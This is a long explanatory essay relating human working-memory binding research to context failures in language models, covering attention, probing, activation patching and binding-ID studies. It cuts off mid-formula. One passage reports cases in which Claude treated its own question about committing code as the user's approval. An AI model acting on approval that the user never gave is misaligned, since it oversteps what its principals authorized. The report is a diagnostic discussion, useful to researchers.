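# Human working-memory research as a guide to context failures in language models

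## Human working memory and a model's context window

Working memory is the small amount of information a person can keep ready for use over a few seconds, such as a door code between reading it and typing it. A language model's closest thing to working memory is its context window, the text it can draw on while producing its next output, including the conversation so far. People make characteristic mistakes when they rely on working memory, and models often make similar-looking mistakes with their context windows.

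*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a 44-message conversation. Early on, the user says that visual material works best for them. Four messages later, they say they prefer reading. Much later, they remark that visual was an earlier choice and no longer holds. Right after this, the model is asked for the learning style in the user's most recent explicit update, and told that later mentions of old choices do not count. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, answered "visual". GPT-4o answered the same prompt correctly.

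A distracted listener could easily make Qwen's mistake, and larger models make it too. On logs of 2,048 warehouse or software-release operations, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state, and Claude Opus 4.8 correctly answered 18 (nine of Opus's responses hit the output limit). Both models answered all 40 correctly when the researchers gave them the final state directly.

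A context failure is a wrong answer or action from a model that received the information it needed earlier in the same session. If context failures arise in the same way as human memory errors, engineers and overseers could use decades of psychology experiments to anticipate them, but the experiments may be misleading if the two kinds of error look alike and have different causes.

### Working memory and long-term memory

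Oberauer, Farrell and colleagues (2016), in *What Limits Working Memory Capacity?*, define working memory as the system that holds mental representations available for processing. It is best known for holding very little. Accuracy falls as the set size, the number of items a person must hold at once, increases. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* gives two famous estimates of the limit, George Miller's seven plus or minus two chunks and Nelson Cowan's later four plus or minus one. A chunk is a unit the person already knows as a whole, so "FBI" counts as one chunk, not three. Without rehearsal, the contents last roughly 15 to 20 seconds.

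Psychologists speak of "working" memory rather than just a short-term store because of experiments that Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch ran in the 1970s. Volunteers held irrelevant material in short-term memory while they reasoned, read prose or learned word lists (Hitch, Allen and Baddeley, 2024, *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*). A full load impaired all three activities, but only moderately, and a small load did little or no harm. Baddeley and Hitch concluded that storage was one part of a larger system, and they added a "central executive" that directs attention and controls what happens to the stored material.

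Long-term memory holds what a person knows from last week or from school, and has no comparably tight limit. Researchers still dispute whether it is a separate store from short-term memory. Cowan described short-term storage as the activated part of long-term memory, while *Short-Term Memory and Long-Term Memory are Still Different* argues that the two are separate.

The division between stored knowledge and working memory is cleaner in a language model than in a person. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that carry what it has learned, and an ordinary session doesn't change them. The context window holds the text of the session. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* makes the same distinction and describes the window as a "working memory" for the model. The window holds far more than human working memory does, though, and several recent Claude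 models accept up to a million tokens, or word pieces, at once.

### Remembering items and remembering bindings

To remember the sentence "Ann has the key, Ben has the map," a listener must keep four items: two names and two objects. The listener must also keep two bindings, which are temporary links between each name and its object. Someone who remembers the items but not the bindings cannot tell the sentence from "Ann has the map, Ben has the key."

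There are *n*! ways to pair *n* names with *n* objects, so remembering only the items leaves 24 possible arrangements for four of each and 40,320 for eight. General knowledge does not help narrow these down, since nothing about Ann suggests a key, and the key may be Ben's tomorrow.

*Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (Oberauer, 2019) distinguishes item memory from binding memory. Oberauer found that the extra mistakes people made on longer word lists were mostly confusions among words that had been on the list. A binding error is reporting something that did occur but belongs to a different item, such as saying "Ann has the map" when the map was mentioned but someone else has it.

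The learning-style mistake is different. "Visual" was the user's learning style earlier in the conversation, but it had since changed. Guo and colleagues call this stale binding, though "old-value error" is a plainer name. If the model had answered with the user's taste in music, it would have confused two variables. Both answers repeat something from the conversation, and scoring answers only as right or wrong doesn't distinguish the two errors.

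### How a transformer draws on its context

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that one Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector, and the running total is called the residual stream at that token's position. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares the residual stream to addressable memory, because components of the model can write information into one part of the vector and later components can read it.

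Attention is the operation that carries information from one position to another. The current position gives each position up to and including itself a score *s*, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of what those positions contain. The weight on position *j* is

*a*<sub>j</sub> = e<sup>*s*<sub>j</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>l</sub> e<sup>*s*<sub>l</sub></sup>

where the sum runs over all the positions in play. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head computes its own scores and weights.

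Suppose a model receives "Ann has the key, Ben has the map. Ben has the" and must supply the next word. If one attention head gives "map" a score of 2, "key" a score of 1, and all other words scores low enough to ignore, the weights are about 0.73 for "map" and 0.27 for "key". The final position receives a mixture of information from both words, mostly from "map", and the rest of the network still has to turn that mixture into one word. Because the weights must sum to 1, a higher score for "key" would reduce the weight on "map" even if the score for "map" stayed the same.

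The model needs a binding to score "map" higher than "key" here. It can form that binding only at certain positions, because each position can draw only on itself and earlier ones. The vector at "Ann" therefore cannot contain the key, which appears later in the text. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) point out in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* that the vector at the name can still work as an address, which a later position then links to the value. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes three ways models find what a name is paired with.

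### The text usually stays, but not always

The main difference between human working memory and a model's context window is whether the material is still available when the question comes. In a typical memory experiment, a person sees a list, which disappears before the question is asked. A transformer receives the list and the question together, and every position can attend to every earlier token. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) concludes that because the model's whole input remains available, the limit must lie in retrieving an earlier item and using it to decide.

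It might be fairer to compare a model to a person who answers with the page still open than to one who answers from memory. Oberauer and colleagues see reasons to think that the capacity limit of working memory also applies to information in plain view when someone has to use several pieces of it at once. The comparison with working memory can therefore still be useful even though the text remains available to the model, but this availability rules out the simplest explanation of a model's error, that the words have faded.

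People also have more control over their working memory than a model has over its context window. They can rehearse one item, drop another and rearrange the rest. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes the standard context window as a passive, read-only buffer, without explicit mechanisms for selecting or transforming its contents. This slightly understates what models can do when they reason in writing before answering, since they can copy out the relevant facts and attend to the copy, although the original text, including any outdated values, remains in the context window.

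Sometimes the context window no longer contains the earlier text. Truncation cuts off part of a history that has grown too long. According to Anthropic, chat interfaces can manage the window on a "first in, first out" basis, dropping the oldest messages. Compaction replaces a long history with a shorter summary from which the model continues. Developers can also clear the results of earlier tool use. An error about a detail that was removed is still a context failure, because the detail appeared earlier in the session, but better attention would not have prevented it.

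The software around a model can cause context failures without deleting anything. Dwyer's *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026) collects cases in which Claude mistook its own messages for the user's. In one, Claude wrote "Shall I commit this progress?" and then treated the question as the user's approval. This looks like a binding error, in which the model retains a message but attributes it to the wrong speaker. Dwyer suspects that the surrounding software mislabelled the message, in which case the model correctly read a transcript that was already wrong. Others have reported similar behaviour with different models and interfaces, which leaves the cause open. Anyone diagnosing such a failure needs the exact text that the model received, which a chat window may not show.

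### Losing information and failing to use it

A model can fail to use information even when the full text is in its input. The relevant fact may never reach the position where the model produces its reply, or it may reach that position but have too little influence on the reply. The output alone doesn't show which of these happened.

Ravulapalli and Chadha show why with a simple model of recall. Let *s* be the probability that the system retains the value in question, *a* the probability that it gets at the value correctly once retained, and *b* the probability of guessing right. If either step fails, the system guesses. Its recall is then

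*p* = *b* + (1 − *b*) · *s* · *a*

Suppose there are 25 possible answers, so that *b* is 0.04, and recall is 52%. The product *s* · *a* must then be 0.5. The system might lose half the values and use the rest perfectly, or keep every value and fail to use half of them. Any other combination with the same product fits just as well. Measuring recall at more set sizes does not help, because the same ambiguity arises at each one. Ravulapalli and Chadha argue that behaviour alone cannot show how much of the failure comes from losing values and how much from failing to use them. They do not assume that transformers literally work in these two steps.

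In 1966, Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone distinguished between the availability of a memory and its accessibility. A person who can't recall a word may recall it immediately when given a hint, which shows that the word was still in memory. Researchers can go further with an open model than with a person, because they can inspect and alter the model's internal state.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to identify a piece of information from a model's activations, the numbers inside it as it processes a text. Guo and colleagues trained one on the final-layer vector at the position where the answer begins, to identify which of 21 possible values was current, and tested it only on dialogues it had not trained on. When the models answered with an old value, the probe still gave the current value an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2% in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained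 on shuffled labels scored only 3.2% to 6.4%. Loss of the current value is therefore a poor explanation for most of these errors, although the probe's scores were about seven points lower than on correct answers.

*Lost with a Map* (2026) reports on 304 updates in 258 dialogues across eight models. The old value could be read out where the user had mentioned it with about 87% to 90% accuracy, and the new value where it was mentioned with 89% to 94%. But a readout at the point of decision barely beat chance at identifying which value was current. Storing both values is roughly item memory, while storing which one applies requires a binding between the value and its current status. This binding was much harder to find. It may have been absent, or present in a form that the readout could not detect.

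A successful probe shows that information is present in a readable form, but the model may not use it. Testing whether it does requires changing the activations and checking whether the answer changes. In activation patching, a common method, researchers run the model on two texts that differ in one detail, such as "Ben has the map" and "Ben has the coin", and copy the activation of a single component from the second run into the first. If the answer changes from "map" to "coin", that component carries information that the answer depends on. As a control, researchers also copy activations from randomly chosen components.

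Guo and colleagues pushed the final-layer vector towards the current value on trials the models had got wrong. The models then made the original kind of error less often than after a random push of the same size, by 39.5 percentage points in Qwen and 69.5 in Llama. This shows that the answer could still be changed at the end of the computation. As the researchers say, it does not locate the original fault, because a strong enough push towards the right answer can hide a mistake made at any earlier point.

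### Three strengths of parallel

People and models can resemble each other in their accuracy, in their errors, or in what causes the errors.

People and language models show a parallel in accuracy when their performance follows the same overall pattern. For example, both might recall fewer pairs correctly as the number of names and objects grows. This is weak evidence that their memories work the same way, since almost any system does worse when the task gets harder. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn against inferring a human-like memory architecture from a curve that resembles a working-memory limit.

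Establishing a parallel in errors requires more: people and models must give the same kinds of wrong answer, and those errors must rise and fall under the same manipulations. If both attributed Ann's object to Ben, and did so more often when the names sounded alike, general difficulty would be a less likely explanation, but the cause would still be uncertain. Gong describes two ways a model could wrongly report a match with a nearby letter in a sequence. Its attention might land on the neighbour, or it might land on the right letter while the content of other letters still influences the decision. Both produce the same wrong answer, but sharper attention would fix only the first problem.

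To show that errors in people and models have the same cause, researchers have to change the supposed cause in both and find that the errors change as the explanation predicts. The evidence will rarely be of the same kind, because experimenters can erase one item's content from a model's activations and leave everything else in place, but with people they mostly have to alter the material, the timing or the task. The cause also has to be something both could share, such as competition between similar items, rather than a particular attention head or brain region. Guo and colleagues claim only a computational analogy with human memory, not a shared biological mechanism.

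## Binding errors in human memory

The idea that bindings are harder to handle than single features comes from research on vision. Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that people must attend to objects one at a time when telling them apart depends on a combination of features. People can spot a red letter among green ones at a glance, but they have to search for a red X among green Xs and red Os. According to the theory, people register colours and shapes across the whole scene at once, and attention then joins the features at one location into an object. Schneegans and Bays (2018), in *New perspectives on binding in visual working memory*, note that later research found the contrast between fast and slow searches less clear-cut.

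### Illusory conjunctions

The theory predicts that people will sometimes combine features wrongly when they lack time to attend to each object. A person who sees a red triangle and a blue circle might report a red circle, an error psychologists call an illusory conjunction.

Treisman and Schmidt looked for such errors in 1982. *Intrusions into the shadow of attention* (Henderson and McClelland, 2020) describes one of their experiments. Participants briefly saw four coloured shapes with a black digit on either side, and a cue then marked where one shape had been. They named the digits, which were their priority, and then described the marked shape. Treisman and Schmidt counted a wrongly reported feature as a conjunction error if it belonged to another shape, and as a feature error if it appeared nowhere in the display. They used the rate of feature errors to estimate guessing. Participants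 made more conjunction errors than feature errors, but the excess disappeared when Treisman and Schmidt dropped the digit task.

Navon and Ehrlich point out in *Illusory conjunctions* (1995) that the versions with and without the digits differed not only in attention but also in how long the display lasted, how uncertain participants were about the location, and how soon they could answer. The delay before answering matters because a participant might see a shape correctly and then forget which colour it had while naming the digits, which would be an error of memory rather than perception.

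Henderson and McClelland tested this possibility with two digits and two coloured letters. With four possible colours, a participant who guessed would name the other letter's colour a quarter of the time and an absent colour half the time. If participants named absent colours on 10% of trials, guessing would account for the other letter's colour on 5%, and only a higher rate would indicate illusory conjunctions. The effect vanished when participants reported the letter before the digits, but they may also have paid less attention to the digits. In a later experiment, participants learned the order of report only after the display had gone. Reporting the letter first then weakened the effect but did not remove it, so memory cannot explain all these errors.

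Illusory conjunctions between closely spaced items may have little to do with binding. Henderson and McClelland attribute most of them to crowding, in which neighbouring shapes make each other harder to perceive. These errors can occur even when the display stays up for 15 seconds.

### Detecting changes

Researchers study binding in memory with tasks such as change detection, in which participants see an array of objects, wait through a short blank interval and say whether a second array is the same. Luck and Vogel reported in 1997 that people did this equally well whether the objects varied in one feature or in four (colour, orientation, size and the presence of a gap). They concluded that working memory stores whole objects, which would mean that binding features together takes up no extra memory capacity.

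This strong version of the claim has not held up. Luck and Vogel also found that two-colour objects were as easy to remember as one-colour objects, but Schneegans and Bays list five studies that failed to replicate this. People remember features better when the features belong to fewer objects, but additional features usually make memory somewhat worse.

Wheeler and Treisman tested bindings more directly in 2002. In some blocks of trials, when coloured squares changed, they took on new colours or locations. In others, the original colours and locations were recombined, so participants could notice the change only if they remembered which colour went with which location. They did worse on the recombined squares when the whole array reappeared, but not when the test showed a single square. Wheeler and Treisman inferred that bindings have their own limited store, which depends on sustained attention.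 Several later studies failed to replicate the difference between the two kinds of test. In other studies, counting backwards during the delay lowered overall performance but did not especially impair memory for bindings.

These disagreements are hard to resolve with change detection alone. A participant who wrongly answers "same" may have forgotten the colour, forgotten where it belonged, or made a mistake in comparing the two arrays.

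### Estimating how often people swap

Delayed estimation gives researchers more information than a yes-or-no test, because people reproduce a feature from memory. A participant might see three coloured squares and, a second later, a marker where one of them had been. The participant then chooses the colour of that square, the target, on a colour wheel. Many wrong answers cluster around the colours of the other squares, and researchers call these swap errors.

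Bays, Catalao and Husain introduced a way to estimate their frequency in 2009. Their mixture model treats each response as a noisy report of the target, a noisy report of a non-target, or a random guess. Following the account in *mixtur* (2022), which describes a software package for such experiments, but with angles in degrees, the probability density of a response *r* is

*p*(*r*) = *p*<sub>T</sub> · φ(*r* − *t*) + *p*<sub>N</sub> · (1/*m*) · Σ<sub>i</sub> φ(*r* − *d*<sub>i</sub>) + *p*<sub>G</sub> · (1/360)

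Here *t* is the target's colour, *d*<sub>1</sub> to *d*<sub>m</sub> are the colours of the *m* non-targets, and φ is a bell-shaped curve wrapped around the circle. The weights *p*<sub>T</sub>, *p*<sub>N</sub> and *p*<sub>G</sub> are the proportions of target reports, swaps and guesses, which sum to 1.

Suppose the target lies at 0° on the wheel and the two non-targets at 120° and 240°. A participant reports the target on 70% of trials, swaps on 20% and guesses on 10%, and the bell curve has a spread of about 20°, which gives it a peak of about 0.02 per degree. If the participant answers 120°, the target contributes almost nothing to the density. The non-target at 120° contributes 0.20 × ½ × 0.02 = 0.002, and guessing contributes 0.10 / 360, or about 0.0003. The probability that the response is a swap is therefore about 88%. For an answer of 90°, it drops to about 70%, because the bell curve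 has fallen to a third of its height while the density from guessing is unchanged.

Researchers have to estimate the weights from many responses, and their estimates depend on what they assume about large errors. Williams, Robinson and Brady (2022), in *There Is no Theory-Free Measure of “Swaps” in Visual Working Memory Experiments*, fitted two models to the same simulated responses. Both fitted well, but the estimated swap rate was 9% under the mixture model and 20% under a rival model. The mixture model counts responses far from every item as guesses, whereas the rival treats them as very noisy memories, some of them of the wrong item. The two estimates diverge most when memory is weak, so a reported rise in swaps under harder conditions may partly reflect the choice of model.

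### Item memory and binding memory in word lists

Oberauer's word-list experiments avoid much of this difficulty, because the experimenter decided which wrong answers were available. Participants saw two, four, six or eight German nouns, one per second, each in its own frame in a row. One second after the last word, a question mark appeared in one frame, and participants chose the word that had been there. The options were the correct word, up to seven other words from the list and up to four new words. On some trials, participants typed the word instead.

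Twenty students took part in each of two experiments. One drew its words from a pool of 1,198, so words rarely repeated. The other used the same 16 words throughout for each participant, which meant a "new" word had often been on a recent list. When the answer options did not include every word on the list, Oberauer kept the words closest to the tested position, because people confuse neighbouring positions most often and a random selection would have made the wrong answers easier to rule out for longer lists.

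To separate the two kinds of memory, Oberauer used a simple model of how people choose. Let *P*<sub>b</sub> be the probability that a person remembers which word was in the tested frame. If they don't, they may still remember which words were on the list, with probability *P*<sub>i</sub>, and guess among the *L* options that came from it. If they remember neither, they guess among all *R* options. This gives

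P(correct) = *P*<sub>b</sub> + (1 − *P*<sub>b</sub>) · [*P*<sub>i</sub>/*L* + (1 − *P*<sub>i</sub>)/*R*]

P(new word) = (1 − *P*<sub>b</sub>) · (1 − *P*<sub>i</sub>) · (*R* − *L*)/*R*

and the remaining responses are other words from the list. With four list words and four new words as options, some invented values show how the two kinds of loss differ:

| Memory | Correct | Other list word | New word |
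|---|---|---|---|
| *P*<sub>b</sub> = 0.6, *P*<sub>i</sub> = 0.9 | 69.5% | 28.5% | 2% |
| Weaker bindings: *P*<sub>b</sub> = 0.4, *P*<sub>i</sub> = 0.9 | 54.3% | 42.8% | 3% |
| Weaker items: *P*<sub>b</sub> = 0.6, *P*<sub>i</sub> = 0.5 | 67.5% | 22.5% | 10% |

Losing bindings mostly produces confusions within the list, while losing items sends people to new words.

Oberauer's participants showed the first pattern as lists grew longer, with *P*<sub>b</sub> falling clearly in both experiments. Estimates of *P*<sub>i</sub> also tended to fall, but there was roughly a one-in-ten chance that the true trend was flat or upwards. A second model assumed graded memory strength instead of all-or-nothing memory. In this model, every option has a baseline strength, item memory adds strength to words from the list, and binding memory adds more to the correct word. The probability of choosing an option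 is proportional to its total strength. Binding strength again fell with longer lists, while item strength rose slightly.

Adding more list words to the response options also made people less accurate, as expected if they remember the items but have lost the bindings. Adding words from outside the list made little difference when words rarely repeated across trials. With the 16 recurring words, the data favoured an effect by about 14 to 1, so words from outside the list did lead to some errors when people knew them from earlier trials.

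In other working-memory tasks, item errors do increase with set size. Oberauer suggests that this happens when the possible answers are too similar. An array of eight distinct colours, for instance, already includes almost every colour that people can easily tell apart. Someone who has lost a binding then can't narrow down the answer by remembering which colours appeared, so their errors look like random guesses.

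### Cowan's objection

Cowan (2022), in *Item-Position Binding Capacity Limits and Word Limits in Working Memory*, accepts that longer lists impair memory for positions but argues that they also impair memory for items. The evidence comes from Oberauer's experiment, which reused 16 words across lists, so people had to know that a word was on the current list and not just on a recent one. Cowan regards this link between a word and a trial as another kind of binding.

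Cowan estimated the share of wrong-answer trials on which people had guessed only among the list words, correcting for list words they would have picked by guessing among all the options. This share should fall as lists get longer if people forget more of the items on longer lists. With two list words and two new words as options, it was 68% for lists of four words, 62% for six and 30% for eight. With four of each, it was 91%, 59% and 48%. There was no reliable decline with six list words and four new ones, but averaged over all three arrangements, the evidence favoured a decline by about 19 to 1.

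The decline is worth taking seriously, but its size is uncertain. People answered about 95% of the questions on four-word lists correctly, so only seven or eight participants contributed to each of those averages. Cowan also excluded negative estimates, which arise when someone picks list words less often than chance. Such a person may be ruling out words they remember from other positions, so there is a reason to exclude them. With the negative estimates included, the first series becomes 36%, 48% and 20%, which is no longer a steady fall. The second still declines, from 91% to 55% to 40%.

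Oberauer's claim that set size does not affect item memory is therefore doubtful when the same words keep recurring. Even in this experiment, binding errors account for most of the difficulty. When people typed their answers, confusions within the list rose from 4% to 32% as lists grew from four to eight words, while answers from outside the list rose from 3% to 13%.

Bartsch and Oberauer (2022), in *The contribution of episodic long-term memory to working memory for bindings*, used pairs of words and pictures, which are closer to names and values in a text than list positions are. Memory for the pairings again declined more steeply than memory for the items. They also found that episodic long-term memory, the memory of particular past events, contributed substantially to binding memory at larger set sizes. A person's score on a long list of pairs therefore partly reflects long-term memory,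 even when the test comes immediately.

### Encoding, storage or retrieval

A swap error could arise at several points. People may link the wrong features while looking at the display, or they may link them correctly and lose the link during the delay. They may also keep the correct links but retrieve the wrong item when cued. Some researchers have also proposed that people who have forgotten the cued item deliberately report another one they remember.

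Much of the evidence suggests that swap errors arise during retrieval. People are more likely to report the wrong item when its cue feature resembles the target's. They also make more swaps when cued with a colour to report a location than when cued with a location to report a colour. If swaps came only from lost bindings, the two rates should be equal, because both tasks rely on the same binding between colour and location.

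McMaster, Tomić and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation in *Swap errors in visual working memory are fully explained by cue-feature variability* by making a cue harder to remember. Ten participants saw six ellipses for two seconds. In some blocks they received a location and reported the orientation of the ellipse there, and in others they received an orientation and reported the ellipse's location. Rounder ellipses have a less distinct orientation, and when orientation was the cue, swaps rose from 48% of trials with the most elongated ellipses to 65% with the roundest.

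The researchers then predicted these rates from the blocks in which the same people reported orientation. They added each person's orientation errors at random to the six orientations on a trial and selected the ellipse whose orientation was then closest to the cue. Selecting the wrong ellipse counted as a swap. The predicted rates closely matched the observed ones, with only weak evidence of a difference at the middle level of elongation. Swaps occur in this simulation without any failure of binding, because the person mistakes one item's orientation for another's and correctly reports the location that goes with it.

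The observed rates come from counting every response that landed closer to a non-target than to the target, which would include some guesses. Two other methods gave lower figures, between 36% and 57%, but the same upward trend. The trend is therefore better supported than the title's claim that cue variability explains every swap.

Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025), in *A flexible Bayesian non-parametric mixture model reveals multiple dependencies of swap errors*, reanalysed these data with a model that estimates how similarity affects swapping, which earlier models specified in advance. The model allows the chance of a swap to depend on similarity in the cue, in the reported feature, or in both. For the ellipses, similarity in the cue alone was enough to explain the swaps, which became steadily more likely as orientations grew more alike.

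A second experiment by McMaster and colleagues used patches of moving dots, with direction of motion as the cue and location as the answer. The reanalysis found that people were most likely to swap the target with a nearby patch moving in the opposite direction. They may have confused opposite directions because they remembered the axis of motion but not which way the dots moved. The effect of nearness is harder to explain by confusion over the cue, since people had to report location. Radmard and colleagues take it as a sign that people sometimes joined a direction to a neighbouring location while viewing the display.

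This is suggestive evidence for encoding errors, but it comes from one dataset with ten participants, whose responses the researchers had to pool. A standard model comparison did not favour including both kinds of similarity, and the conclusion depends on a further test against simulated data. The researchers acknowledge that a retrieval error might produce the same dependence on location.

Some brain recordings also support the idea that swap errors arise during retrieval. Alleman, Panichello and colleagues (2024), in *The neural basis of swap errors in working memory*, conclude that swaps come from selecting the wrong item among correctly remembered ones. Radmard, Bays and Lengyel, in *Setting Up for Failure* (2025), trained small neural networks to make different kinds of swap errors. The networks' internal activity resembled recordings from macaques only when similar cues made swaps more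 likely. However, *Alpha phase coding supports feature binding during working memory maintenance* (2026) cites a study in which researchers could reconstruct the location a person wrongly reported from memory-related activity, but not the location the cue referred to. That result is evidence against random guessing, but it fits poorly with the idea that the correct item remained in memory to be selected.

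The evidence that bindings are lost in storage comes mainly from tasks that people do during the delay. In *Attention is Required for Maintenance of Feature Binding in Visual Working Memory* (2014), a harder visual search during the delay led to less precise recall and more responses away from the target. Schneegans and Bays mention an earlier study that found no special effect of visual search on bindings. Even a clear increase in swaps would be ambiguous, because the search might make people's memory of the cue feature less precise without affecting the bindings. *A dynamic neural resource model bridges sensory and working memory* (2024) similarly attributes changes in swap rates over time to memory for locations, which degrades during the delay so that the cue picks out the wrong item more often.

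### Signatures to look for in a model

Some of these patterns depend on people no longer seeing the display. Swap rates change with the length of the delay and with how long people saw the items. A transformer whose input still contains the full text has no obvious equivalent of either, so the absence of these effects in a model would be weak evidence about binding. The following patterns carry over to a test in which a model reads who has which object and must then say what Ben has.

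1. Wrong answers should come from the supplied objects more often than guessing predicts. To check this, the test must also offer plausible objects that never appeared in the text.

2. As the number of pairs grows, confusions among the supplied objects should increase much faster than answers from outside the text.

3. Errors should favour particular competitors. People swap most with items whose cues resemble the one they receive, including neighbouring positions in a list, so a model should give Ben the object of someone with a similar name, or of someone mentioned nearby, more often than that of an arbitrary person.

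4. Making the cues more alike should increase swaps even if the objects stay equally distinct. Asking in the other direction, "Who has the map?", makes the object the cue, so similar names should then cause fewer swaps and similar objects more.

5. Extra answer options should hurt mainly when they come from the text. New objects should do little harm unless the model has met them in a similar role before, as Oberauer's participants had with the 16 recurring words.

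## How language models link names to values in text

It is easier to test a model for these patterns with some idea of how it finds an answer. Suppose it reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. Who loves pie?" In the open models that researchers have examined, the computation runs roughly as follows:

1. At "pie" in the list, attention brings in information from "Pete", which comes just before it. The vector at "pie" now carries a record of which statement it belongs to, together with a pointer to "Pete".
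2. At "pie" in the question, attention finds the earlier "pie" and copies this information.
3. The final position, where the answer will begin, collects the information from the question.
4. Later layers use it to find "Pete" in the list and copy the name to the output.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) traced these steps in *Mixing Mechanisms*. In layers 16 to 18 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the final position held information about where to look, and it held the answer itself only afterward. Blocking attention from the final position to the item in the question and the word after it, in just six layers, cut accuracy from 98% to 8%.

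This account took several years to piece together and grew out of a simpler one.

### Binding IDs

In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that a model gives each name and its value a matching internal tag, called a binding ID. In their example, a text places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. "Alice" and "France" would share one tag, and "Bob" and "Thailand" another. To say which city Bob lives in, the model would find the country with Bob's tag and then name its capital.

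They tested two predictions, mainly on LLaMA-30B with texts about two people and two countries. One was factorizability, the prediction that the vector at each word contains all the information the model needs about that word and its tag. In a text that paired Alice with France and Bob with Thailand, they replaced the vector at "France" with the vector for another country, such as Peru, from the same place in a different text. They left all the other vectors unchanged. As predicted, the model then matched Alice with Peru and still matched Bob with Thailand.

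The other prediction was position independence. If the model matches tags, changing where the tagged vectors appear to be in the text shouldn't affect its answers. Feng and Steinhardt altered the position information so that the two names seemed to swap places. LLaMA's answers barely changed, whereas a model that paired names and countries by location would have switched them. However, countries whose apparent position moved later in the text did become somewhat more likely as answers, whichever person the question was about.

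They also changed the tags directly. They subtracted the vector in first place from the vector in second place and averaged this difference over many texts. They then added the average to the first country's vector and subtracted it from the second's, which should swap the tags without affecting the countries themselves. Accuracy on the original pairings fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. When they also swapped the names' tags, so that the original pairs matched again, accuracy returned to at least 97%. Using random vectors instead had almost no effect.

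Feng and Steinhardt examined models from two families and found binding IDs in every sufficiently large one, but they also found a question-answering task that models solved with a different mechanism.

### The order index

The tag that links a name to its value turned out to be largely the item's position in a list. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, gave Llama2-7B lists of seven objects in boxes. One list began with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. They found a direction in the vectors for the box labels along which the boxes lay in list order. They called this positional information an ordering ID, or order index.

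They then moved Box Z's vector along that direction in equal steps and asked the model what the box contained. The correct answer was "coffee". After one step the model answered "stone", and after further steps "map", "map", "string", "watch" and "meat". Each place in the list covers a range along the direction, so a fixed step can stay within one range or jump over the next. This is why the model gave "map" twice and skipped "coat", the fourth object.

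An order index is consistent with position independence because Feng and Steinhardt moved vectors that the model had already computed, so each vector kept the tag from its original place in the list.

Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, tested whether the index reflects the order of the names or the order of the facts. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but appears in the second fact. Zhou compared the model's internal state after questions about people like Carol with its average state for each place in the list. In at least 96% of cases, the state was closer to the average for the fact's place than to the average for the name's place. In further tests with filler text, the index followed the order of the facts, not their distance from the question in tokens.

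The index also carries over between texts. Zhou measured how the state at the final position changes when the question switches from one fact to another, averaged this change over many lists, and added it to the state for a question about a new list of four facts. Qwen2.5-7B then answered with the intended fact from the new list in 84% of cases, Gemma-3-4B in 54% and Llama-3.1-8B in 36%. Random changes of the same size almost never produced the intended answer. In short paragraphs with varied wording, the rates fell to 45%, 42% and 14%, respectively.

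A single index is not enough when each person has several attributes. For example, Sean might come from Phoenix and live in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) found in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* that two models arrange such values in a grid. One direction gives the order of the people and the other gives the order of the relations, so "Berlin" is in the cell for the second person and second relation. Disturbing the vectors within this grid made the models much less accurate, while disturbing them in random directions had little or no effect.

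### Three ways to find a value

Earlier work showed that an order index explains models' answers well for lists of two or three statements. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that it explains answers poorly for longer lists, and that models also use two other mechanisms.

The positional mechanism finds the place of the relevant statement and reads the answer from that place. The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question to find the statement that contains it. The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer to the answer word itself. Normally all three lead to the same answer, so the researchers built pairs of texts that separate them:

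| | Original text | Counterfactual text |
|---|---|---|
| First statement | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Second statement | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Third statement | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Fourth statement | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They ran the model on both texts and copied the vector at the final position from the counterfactual run into the original run, just before the model retrieved its answer. Each mechanism then predicts a different word:

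| What guides the answer | What happens in the original text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional: the second statement | The model reads the second statement | jam |
| Lexical: Ann | The model finds Ann's statement | ale |
| Reflexive: a pointer to "pie" | The model finds "pie" | pie |
| Nothing from the copied vector | The model answers the original question | tea |

The copied vector could produce the answer "pie" by containing either the answer itself or a pointer to it. To find out which, the researchers changed the counterfactual so that Ann loved cod, which the original text never mentions. Copying the vector at the same layer did not make the model answer "cod", but copying it one layer later did. So at the earlier layer, the vector held a pointer that works only if its target is in the text.

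When the answer comes last in its statement, as it does for "What does Pete love?", models support the order index mostly with the lexical mechanism. They use the reflexive mechanism when the answer comes first, as it does for "Who loves pie?"

With 20 statements, the positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from statements near the one the copied index indicated. The positional signal in the middle became more diffuse as lists lengthened from three statements to 20. The same pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did two of the ten tasks, and two models did all ten.

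Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in one formula, which gives each statement *i* a score:

*Y*<sub>i</sub> = *w*<sub>pos</sub> · N(*i*; *i*<sub>P</sub>, σ) + *w*<sub>lex</sub> · δ(*i*, *i*<sub>L</sub>) + *w*<sub>ref</sub> · δ(*i*, *i*<sub>R</sub>)

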